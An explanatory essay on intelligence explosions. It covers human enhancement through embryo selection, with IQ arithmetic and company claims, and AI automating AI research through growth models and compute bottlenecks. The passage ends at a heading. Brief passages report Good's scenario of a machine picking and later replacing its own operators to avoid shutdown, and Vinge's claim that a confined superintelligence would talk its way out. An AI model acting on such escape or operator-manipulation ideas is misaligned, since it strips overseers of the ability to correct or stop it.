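# Rapid increases in human or artificial intelligence: the risks, and whether society can steer them

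## What is a rapid increase in intelligence, and why did people begin to worry about one?

A rapid increase in intelligence is a rise in a society's problem-solving ability that is faster than the society can adjust to. The rise could happen in people, through methods that make them or their children more intelligent (human intelligence amplification), or in machines, through artificial intelligence (AI). In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the AI risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2012) begins his timeline of worries about machines in 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world and urged his readers to destroy them all. The modern worry began about a century later, when a few mathematicians noticed that designing an intelligent machine itself takes intelligence, so a machine that was good enough at it could speed up its own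 improvement.

### Intelligence, IQ, wisdom and motives

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems where the bottleneck is thinking, rather than strength, money or time. Examples include proving a theorem, finding the fault in an engine and guessing how a rival will answer an offer. Because the definition concerns performance, it applies equally to a person, a program or a committee, and it leaves open whether a machine understands or feels anything.

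The intelligence quotient, or IQ, is one partial measure of this ability in people. Test-takers solve puzzles involving patterns, vocabulary, arithmetic and short-term memory, and their results are compared with those of other people of the same age. The scale puts the average at 100 and about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115. An IQ is therefore closer to a rank than to a quantity, and a score of 140 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 70. Far above the normal range, the scale loses its meaning because there are too few people to compare. IQ tests also leave out knowledge of a field, persistence, the kind of originality that takes months to show, and the use of tools. Vernor Vinge guessed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

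Wisdom is good judgement about which ends to pursue and which risks to take. A chemist may be brilliant at synthesis and hopeless at deciding what is worth synthesising. Good motives are different again, since a clever swindler may judge his risks well and still mean harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this separation to machines in his "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (John Burden and colleagues, 2023) explains that he was answering people who assume a more intelligent system would naturally settle on better goals. *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, 2012) draws the practical consequence that if a machine is too powerful for anyone to stop, and its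 goals differ from ours, the result could be a disaster for everything we value. The thesis is about what is possible and leaves open how often ability and good judgement go together in practice.

### Four ways for intelligence to grow

A society has more intelligence at work if its members are smarter, think faster, or work together better, or if there are more of them.

Smarter individuals can solve problems that their predecessors could not solve at all. Governments made people smarter by adding iodine to salt, since iodine deficiency damages the developing brain, and embryo selection might also make people smarter in future. The equivalent in machines is a new AI model that proves theorems the old one could not prove, no matter how many attempts it was given.

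A society with more minds can work on more problems at once. Population growth and the opening of universities to women both had this effect. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) cites a 1993 finding by the economist Michael Kremer that over the last million years the human population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. In Kremer's model, more people produce better technology, which in turn supports more people. An AI company can add minds by running more copies of the same model, either by using new chips or by reducing the computing power each copy needs. Much recent modelling of AI progress covers only this kind of gain, so Ord thinks "labour explosion" is a better name for what the models describe. He also notes that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate each other's work and have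 to coordinate.

A faster mind reaches the same answers sooner. Nobody knows how to double the speed of a human brain, although a calculator helps a person do arithmetic more quickly. A program runs faster whenever its owner moves it to faster chips. Vinge called a human-level mind running at very high speed "weak superhumanity" and thought it much inferior to a mind capable of deeper thought. He suggested that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years of experience, would probably never reach a human insight. The comparison is only an intuition, but it shows why speed and depth need separate names.

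Better organisation lets a group do more even if its members stay the same. Scientific journals do this for researchers. Vinge gave the example of Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity without it. Similarly, a developer can divide a task among many AI agents and have some check the others' work.

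All four can happen in both people and machines, but at different speeds. Raising and training another engineer takes about two decades, while the owner of a trained AI model can add copies as fast as they can rent computers.

### Rapid compared with what?

Whether a change is rapid depends on how long laws, habits and defences take to adjust to it. Suppose a parliament needs five years to draft a law on some technology and bring it into force. If the technology's power doubles every ten years, it will grow by about 40 per cent in that time, and the law will still more or less fit. If the power doubles every six months, it will grow about a thousandfold, and the law will be out of date before it takes effect.

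*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that AI that accelerates research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and with it a quick succession of decisions that are hard to reverse. If "a few" means four, the same five-year law would span about 125 years of change at the old pace, roughly the time from the first aeroplanes to the present.

Ord expects AI that improves AI to speed up the growth of capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside the company, or society's ability to understand and respond. The same systems could also speed up the defences, but he doubts the defences would keep up. He also argues that legislators and engineers usually write good rules after something has gone wrong on a modest scale. If each new system is a large jump beyond the last, they never get to see the modest failures. Both points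 seem right as descriptions of how institutions behave now, but whether institutions could use AI to become quicker is much less certain.

The human case looks different on this measure, because children who are more intelligent than their parents still need about twenty years to grow up and start working. That is very slow compared with AI research, though fairly quick compared with constitutional reform.

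### The early arguments

John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, came close to the central idea in lectures of 1949. Below a certain critical size, he said, automata can build only automata simpler than themselves, and above it each could build something more complex, in a process that might become "explosive". Two years later Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect them to take control. The British mathematician I. J. Good put the pieces together in 1959, according to Muehlhauser's timeline, but the version that everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

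1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". (Later writers, following Bostrom, say superintelligence: an AI system far beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

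The first three steps are close to true by definition, and the fourth is where the argument could fail. Ord points out that it assumes the process repeats, with each machine designing a successor that is a better designer than itself. The process could stall if each improvement were harder to find than the last, a possibility Good did not consider. Today, "intelligence explosion" means a sharp speed-up in AI progress, caused by AI doing AI research, so that years of advances take months or less.

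Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition makes human safety depend on the machine's advice just when its makers can no longer check that advice. In 1970 Good returned to the problem and rejected switching off the power as a remedy. He wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, have them well paid, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. People would therefore have to watch the machine's motivation, he thought, as they should with politicians.

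Good favoured building the machine. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", which Vinge, Ord, and Burden and colleagues all leave out when they quote him. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". So from the beginning, the argument allowed both that the machine might end the human race and that people might need it to survive. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued similarly in 1988 that only a fast-growing culture has a chance of surviving the plagues and asteroids that will come sooner or later. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000. That prediction was wrong, but it is a stronger reason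 to distrust his dates than to reject the rest of his argument.

In *The Ignorance Explosion*, Julius Lukasiewicz (1974) argued that the stock of knowledge keeps growing while one person's capacity to absorb it stays about the same, so each person understands a shrinking share of the world they depend on. This explosion of ignorance doesn't require an ultraintelligent machine. When Lukasiewicz does discuss such a machine, he repeats Good's claim about survival but softens it with a "may". He adds that the machine might take over and make people redundant, and he doubts that a "merely intelligent man" could predict its effects at all. Growing ignorance would also make a rapid change harder to manage, because people would struggle to guide something they no longer understood.

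Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the worry its best-known form at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He described four routes to minds beyond the human: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought any of these would be enough to speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligences. He compared the change to the rise of humans, who can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out actions in their heads. He called the event the Singularity, the point past which existing models of the future stop working, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

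Vinge argued that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first, because every advance in automation brings such a large advantage in trade and war. He thought confinement would fail too, since a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers will eventually talk his way out. Rules built into the machine would make it less capable than rivals without them. Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was safer, but he was not convinced. He worried that amplified individuals could form "a rather sinister elite", because people have evolved to treat competition as deadly, and he thought a mind built from nothing might turn out kinder.

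Vinge also said the Singularity might never come if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, or if the critics Roger Penrose and John Searle were right to doubt that anyone could build a thinking machine. In that case, he expected hardware progress to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work behind it. Burden and colleagues report no such levelling in the computing used to train the leading AI systems, which doubled about every two years until around 2010 and has doubled more than once a year since. Part of that growth came from buying more chips, so it is weaker evidence for Vinge's view than it looks.

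Others thought these ideas were exaggerated. The astronomer Martin Rees put Vinge at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and likened belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden and colleagues, who take AI risk seriously, call his scepticism reasonable for its time, since the early writers had neither a formal theory nor observations to support their claims. *The intelligence explosion revisited* raises a more specific objection. Human brains have changed little over historical time, while "techne", the ability to solve problems with the help of tools and other artefacts, has improved enormously and differs more from person to person than intelligence does. If machines have to overtake people in techne, they would probably do so gradually, and human organisations might keep control of the process. This objection concerns the speed of the change and leaves Good's account of the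 eventual outcome mostly intact.

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could benefit humanity enormously. On this view, people might influence whether the outcome is beneficial or harmful, which Good had left uncertain.

### Three claims

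The worst outcome discussed in this literature is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what the future could have held. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if everyone lived. Many lesser harms, such as a war or the collapse of a profession, would be terrible but leave people able to recover.

Two kinds of response come up repeatedly, monitoring and steering. Monitoring means measuring a change regularly, and well and early enough to act on the results. Steering is deliberate collective action that changes the speed, order or direction of a development. Ord's list of possible restrictions on AI that improves AI includes both: careful monitoring, a speed limit on how much capability may rise in a month, compulsory pauses at set levels, and bans on certain methods. The speed limit would be of little use unless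 someone could measure how fast capability was rising.

The case for worry then comes down to three claims, each of which could be true or false whatever one thinks of the sceptics' tone:

- A large and rapid rise in intelligence is possible, in people or in machines.
- Its harms could exceed humanity's power to manage them.
- Deliberate steering could make the outcome better.

Someone can accept the first claim and deny the second, as optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil do. Vinge was fairly confident of the first two and torn about the third. He thought nobody could stop the Singularity, but he also wrote that people are free to set its initial conditions, much as a small push can start an avalanche. He admitted that the right push may not be clear.

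## How fast could human intelligence rise?

Over much of the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests in industrial countries rose by about three IQ points per decade. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s. He noticed that people who took both an old test and a new one did better on the old one, because it compared them with an earlier, lower-scoring generation. Americans gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points on a test of visual patterns in thirty years.

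The usual explanations for the rise in IQ scores are better food, fewer childhood infections, more schooling and more practice with abstract puzzles, though researchers disagree about how much each contributed. The rise has since stalled in several rich countries and reversed in some. In Norway, scores peaked among men born in the mid-1970s and then fell. The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg showed in 2018 that both the rise and the fall appear when brothers are compared with each other. Brothers have the same parents, so the reversal can't be mainly due to less intelligent people having more children.

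Researchers disagree about whether people really became more intelligent. The gains were large on pattern puzzles but small on vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge. If a gain of 30 points in a century is taken at face value, the average person of 1900 would score about 70 today, close to the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. Flynn found this absurd. He also pointed out that the Dutch gains should have multiplied the number of geniuses and caused a cultural renaissance, but nobody had noticed one. He later concluded that people had learned to classify things and to reason about hypothetical cases, as science and modern work require. This is a real improvement in some kinds of problem-solving, but probably much smaller than the scores suggest.

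### Choosing among embryos

The method of raising intelligence that parents can already buy is embryo selection. It works as follows:

1. A clinic collects eggs, fertilises them outside the body (in vitro fertilisation, or IVF) and grows the embryos for a few days.
2. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and reads its DNA.
3. A computer calculates a polygenic score for each embryo. It counts the genetic variants that go with higher test results and weights each one by the strength of the link. Researchers estimate the weights by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people.
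4. The parents implant the embryo with the highest score.

The parents choose among children they could have had anyway, without changing any DNA. This limits the gain, because siblings differ less in their genes than strangers do. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo equals the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the scores among one couple's embryos, in IQ points, multiplied by the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* random draws exceeds the average. That number is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

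*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates how much IQ could be gained by selecting embryos with a perfect genetic predictor. It assumes that genetic differences among siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, half that of IQ in the whole population. The best of ten embryos would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points. The same assumption puts the lowest and highest of ten siblings about 23 points apart. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a sympathetic blog post, expresses surprise at this gap.

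Real predictors are far from perfect. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested the best score of the time, which explained only 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. A score's variance, which is the square of its spread, is half as large among siblings as in the population. If the score explains a share *r*² of the variance in IQ, its spread among siblings is therefore 15 × *r* ÷ √2, or 2.2 points for *r*² = 0.043. The team simulated embryos by pairing the genomes of young Greek men at random. Choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle, gained about 2.5 points, and choosing from ten gained about 3. The gain is proportional to *r*, so a predictor must explain four times as much variance to double the gain.

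These are averages, and any one child may turn out quite differently. Karavani and colleagues estimated that, with parents of average intelligence and a future score that explains 15 per cent of the variance, the best of ten embryos would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95 per cent range of 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of falling below 100. They also checked predictions of height against 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*.

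IVF also reduces the gain, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant, and the parents then have to use the next best. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on 2016 and 2017 technology, estimated that selecting among ten embryos would gain about 3 IQ points. After it allowed for the losses in two real groups of patients, the estimate fell to 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other.

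### What the companies claim

The claims have grown since then. In September 2026, the American company Nucleus Genomics announced a new set of models called Vitruvian. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports from the company's white paper that the best and worst of ten embryos should differ by 14.3 IQ points. Parents who would otherwise have implanted an average embryo can therefore expect to gain only half of the advertised "14 points", about 7, by choosing the best one. With five embryos, they can expect to gain about 5.

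The arithmetic behind this is sound. Nucleus says its score explains 19 per cent of the variance in ability between siblings. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, as is commonly estimated, they have a spread of about 10.6 points. The spread of the scores is then 10.6 × √0.19, or 4.6 points, and 1.54 times this is 7.1. The table applies the formula to all three predictors and ignores losses in IVF.

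| Embryos | Best embryo's lead, in standard deviations | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain with the 2019 predictor | Gain with Nucleus's claimed predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 7.1 | 15.0 |

The 19 per cent figure is the doubtful part. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large research database, but "IQ" there means the result of a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. The company adjusted its result upwards to allow for the test's unreliability. This is a legitimate way to estimate the score's link with underlying ability, but the result then depends on the size of the adjustment. All the siblings had European ancestry, and such scores usually predict less well in other populations.

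A score can also look more useful than it is because some variants are more common in families with more money or better schools. These variants help predict which family a child comes from, which doesn't help a couple choose between their embryos. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore argues that companies have to test their scores between siblings. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* attributes about half of the predictive power of the scores it examined to differences between families.

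Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, reported for American public radio that Herasight, a rival company, also sells embryo screening for IQ. An earlier preprint, *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, reports that Herasight's score explains 16.4 per cent of the variance in results on a reasoning test. If the score explained as much of the variance between siblings, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add 6.6 IQ points on average. If it explained half as much, the gain would be 4.7 points.

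In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critic simulated 100,000 families using the best genetic score he thought this type of data could ever support, and found a gain of about 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* had put the ceiling at 9. Nucleus's claim of 7 falls between these supposed limits, so the dispute is over a few points.

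Nobody has yet checked any of these figures in adults who were selected as embryos, since the first baby selected with polygenic scores was born in mid-2020. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for fertility doctors in the United States, concluded in December 2025 that the technology was unproven and that clinics should not use it. A week before the Vitruvian launch, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately pick the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog's objection seems fair even if the average gain is real, because a score that explains a fifth of the variance between siblings will often rank the wrong embryo first.

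### Stronger methods

Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten would help more than most future improvements in prediction, but a woman produces only a limited number of eggs in one IVF cycle. Laboratories might get more by turning skin or blood cells into stem cells, and those into eggs. Japanese researchers bred healthy mice this way in the 2010s, but human eggs are harder to make. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University used a different method, putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and fertilising them. Most of the embryos stopped growing early, and the rest had abnormal chromosomes. This method also needs a donated egg for every egg it makes, so it could help infertile couples but would not supply hundreds of embryos to choose from.

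If laboratories could make both eggs and sperm from stem cells, they could repeat the selection without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom called this iterated embryo selection. A laboratory picks the best embryos, turns stem cells from them into new eggs and sperm, combines these to make more embryos, and starts again. Shulman and Bostrom allowed six months or less for the eggs and sperm to mature, so ten rounds might take about five years, whereas ten human generations take more than two centuries. *Iterated embryo selection* says the method could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations, and that the main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells.

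Repeated crossing among a few donors also causes inbreeding, while using many donors leaves the child only distantly related to the parents who raise it. Nobody knows whether scores estimated from ordinary people would still predict anything for a genome far outside the range of anyone who has ever lived. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guessed that a first batch of embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million, which a clinic could then spread over many families.

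Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly. *Embryo Editing* (2016) argues that this has an advantage over selection because a clinic could edit just the embryo it is about to implant, and would not lose most of the gain if that embryo failed. But a polygenic score only identifies stretches of DNA associated with higher test results. To make edits, a laboratory would need to know exactly which DNA letters cause the differences, and researchers mostly don't know this for intelligence. Each variant also adds very little, so a large gain would take many edits, each of which might damage something else. The edited babies that a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 had changes to a single gene, intended to protect them from HIV. Two American companies, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said in 2025 that they would research embryo editing to prevent disease. Many countries forbid implanting an edited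 embryo. Writing a whole genome from scratch would avoid the limits of both selection and editing, but *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated the cost at about a billion dollars.

Brain implants appeal to people who want fast results because they would work on adults. Existing implants let paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer. These implants restore lost abilities, and no trial has shown one making a healthy person better at solving hard problems. Healthy people can already use a computer with their hands and eyes, so an implant would have to improve their thinking, not just their connection to the computer.

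The philosopher David Pearce has the most ambitious vision of change in living people. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) expects improvements to embryos to accumulate over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, too slowly for an intelligence explosion. He thinks the fast route is for adults to edit their own genes with the help of AI, become more intelligent, and use the added intelligence to make better edits. This resembles Good's argument about machines, except that people redesign themselves.

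Pearce's own example shows how hard this would be. Mice with extra copies of one gene learned better but also became more sensitive to pain, so he imagines a second edit to counteract that side effect, and then software to manage the growing number of edits and their interactions. He also admits that proper trials in long-lived humans would take decades. Each round of his feedback loop would have to last long enough to find out whether an edit worked, unless people were willing to make the next one without knowing. Many of the genes that affect intelligence do so during brain development, so changing them in an adult may achieve little.

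Any forecast for these methods is therefore mostly guesswork. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, which favours them, describes the figures in its summary table as "made-up numbers". By late 2026, companies were selling methods that would probably add a few IQ points, but nobody had demonstrated one that would add 30.

### What a small rise in the average does to the top

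A small rise in average IQ greatly increases the number of people with very high scores. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 145 is three standard deviations above the average, and about 0.135 per cent of people score higher. If the average rose to 110 and the spread stayed the same, 145 would be only 2.33 standard deviations above it, and about 0.98 per cent would score higher. In a country where a million children are born each year, the number above 145 would rise from 1,350 to 9,800, about sevenfold, and the number above 160 would grow nearly fourteenfold. If a few exceptional people make most of the difficult discoveries, research could change much more than the rise in the average would lead us to expect.

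This assumes that everyone takes part. IVF accounts for about one American birth in 40. If selection raised the scores of all those children by 5 points, the national share above 145 would rise from 0.135 to about 0.141 per cent, too small a change to notice. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* argues that IVF use is unlikely ever to exceed about 10 per cent of Americans, because it is expensive and unpleasant. Even if a tenth of children were born through IVF and each gained 10 points, the share would rise to only about 1.6 times its current level. Flynn's missing renaissance is another reason for caution, because a shift in test scores can produce many more high scorers without producing more people who can do what high scorers used to do.

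### The wait for the children to grow up

An embryo that parents choose in late 2026 would be born in 2027 and could become a researcher around 2050. If a much stronger method takes another ten years to reach clinics, the first researchers born through it would start work around 2060. Better laboratory methods can shorten the time needed to breed embryos, but not the time children need to grow up. If the enhanced generation then invents a better method, the children born through that method will need another twenty-odd years to grow up, so each cycle of the feedback loop takes about a generation. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, and much larger ones if clinics could combine it with eggs and sperm made from stem cells.

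Many people who worry about AI think human enhancement is too slow to matter, because if superintelligence arrives within fifteen years, children born from embryos selected today will still be at school. They would rather spend the money on making AI safe, and some add that a safe superintelligence could develop human enhancement faster than people can.

Advocates reply that nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive. They argue that if there is a fair chance it takes forty years, because progress slows or governments slow it down, bringing enhancement forward by ten years could put thousands of unusually able people to work before the critical period. Some of them think a few hundred million dollars could make strong methods technically ready within five to ten years. That seems optimistic given the state of research on making human eggs, and it doesn't include the time the children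 would need to grow up. People also disagree about whether these children would, as adults, lower the danger or add to it.

Both sides can accept the same biology, because they disagree mainly about how likely superintelligence is to arrive late. Someone who sees a 5 per cent chance that it arrives after 2060 should expect embryo selection to offer little protection against AI, while someone who sees a 40 per cent chance has reason to start now. A method that worked on adults would make these dates matter less, because it would remove the twenty-year wait for children to grow up.

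## Could AI speed up its own improvement?

Unlike a child, a new AI model can help to build its successor as soon as its training ends. The feedback loop this makes possible has two steps, as Chan, Winter and colleagues set out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026):

1. AI systems take over research tasks, so an AI company has in effect a larger, faster and more able research staff.
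2. That staff builds better AI systems, which enlarge the staff again.

Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning algorithms, training data and code. A company can start using a better program almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

AI could make a company's research staff very large. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would equal the daily output of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of people in research. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing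 power than today's models, and that OpenAI would leave none for its customers.

Feedback loops are common in technology. Better chips, for example, run better software for designing chips. People still do most of the work in such loops, so each improvement speeds up only a small part of the process. AI could take over a growing share of the work, and each improvement would then speed up more of the process. Several things could still slow or stop the loop.

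### Ideas get harder to find

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, they have needed more and more people to keep progress at the same rate. An AI workforce would face the same problem, so whether AI progress speeds up depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements.

Ord starts from a simple growth equation:

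dA/dt = k × A^p

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the initial pace. The exponent p determines how strongly current capability affects the speed of further progress. (Ord calls the exponent r, but most other researchers use that letter for a different quantity.) Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate that Chan and colleagues use for recent gains in the efficiency of AI training.

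| Exponent p | First four doublings, in months | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5, 6.4, 9.0, 12.7 | about 28 years |
| 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | just under 4 years |
| 1.39 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 | about 18 months |

With an exponent below 1, capability keeps rising but each doubling takes longer. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. Above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, which is 19 months in the last row. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Something would slow the growth first, but the equation might describe a large part of the rise before then.

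The exponent comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add, and is normally 1 or less because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, the exponent on A is below 1 and progress gradually fades.

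Full automation changes this because L then depends on A. If engineers double the efficiency of AI researchers, the same chips can run twice as many. Replacing L with a multiple of A turns Jones's equation into Ord's, with p = 1 + λ − β.

The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. If doubling the research effort doubles the efficiency of the software, r is 1, and if it quadruples the efficiency, r is 2. Both r and p are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but their values can differ a good deal. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, for example, r is 2 but p is only 1.3. We can use r to work out whether progress would accelerate, but we need p to work out how quickly.

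### Are the returns high enough?

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared its growth with that of software efficiency, which doubles when software needs half as much computing power for the same performance. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent range for language models was about 1.1 to 3.2, but the ranges for the other two fields extended well below 1.

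Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress would become if AI did all the research, r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed it. They averaged the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so p is 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then makes progress about 31 per cent faster, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. After eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

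The 17-month estimate depends heavily on that λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, the opposite of the usual assumption in Jones's model. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone. However, the speed depends on the difference between λ and β. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

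Ho and Whitfill also acknowledge that their data are weak. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from elsewhere, such as a technique from computer vision that most language models now use. The researchers had only an average rate of software progress for each field, not a record of how that rate changed over time. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on more chips, which would make r too high. Leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training would make r too low.

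Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing from late 2022 onwards. These grew so quickly that the same arithmetic gives about 0.96. With estimates this close to 1, a modest error in the data could change whether the model predicts an explosion or a slowdown.

### Can researchers do without more chips?

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. By one estimate, OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments and other development work. If a company had a million AI systems doing research but no more chips than it has now, most of those systems might be unable to run experiments.

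Ho and Whitfill made a rough correction for this. They estimated that about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending went on computing and one-third on people, and used these shares to measure how much each contributes. If the workforce grows but the number of chips stays fixed, the effective value of r is a third of the original estimate. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low to sustain the loop. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculated therefore requires both a high r and AI researchers finding a way to make progress with far fewer experiments each.

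It is unclear whether AI could speed up its own improvement. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test how easily research labour can replace computing power. Their two versions of the model gave opposite results. If useful experiments can stay small, extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, adding labour helps little without adding chips, and vice versa. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve the problem in the second case. They reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but they also let companies train still larger models, which then need larger experiments.

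Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. AI companies could run this experiment themselves, and we would learn more from it than from another estimate based on old spending data.

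AI progress could also speed up greatly before a shortage of chips stopped the loop. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which labour and computing are complements, and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, so that a year of progress would take about 12 days. The limit of 30 comes from an assumed number in the formula, so it only illustrates what a bottleneck might allow.

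The supply of chips would probably grow in any case. Better AI brings in more revenue, which companies can spend on more chips to produce better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say this is already happening at individual companies. This loop is slower than the software loop because it requires making chips and supplying electricity, but it could keep AI progress accelerating even if software alone could not.

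### Data and the work that is left over

AI models have learned mainly from text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. Companies have partly got round this in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. Much AI research also has quick tests. For example, an agent can change a training program and see whether it runs faster. Biology is harder because a more capable AI can't make a cell culture grow faster.

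Some research tasks may also remain hard to automate for a long time. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. If they have to do only a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times faster.

The same problem can arise within the software. If training a model has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others, and predict "growth spurts" that end when the less improved parts become the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks. But they have no data on which tasks would remain or how much these would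 slow the rest.

### How long does one turn of the loop take?

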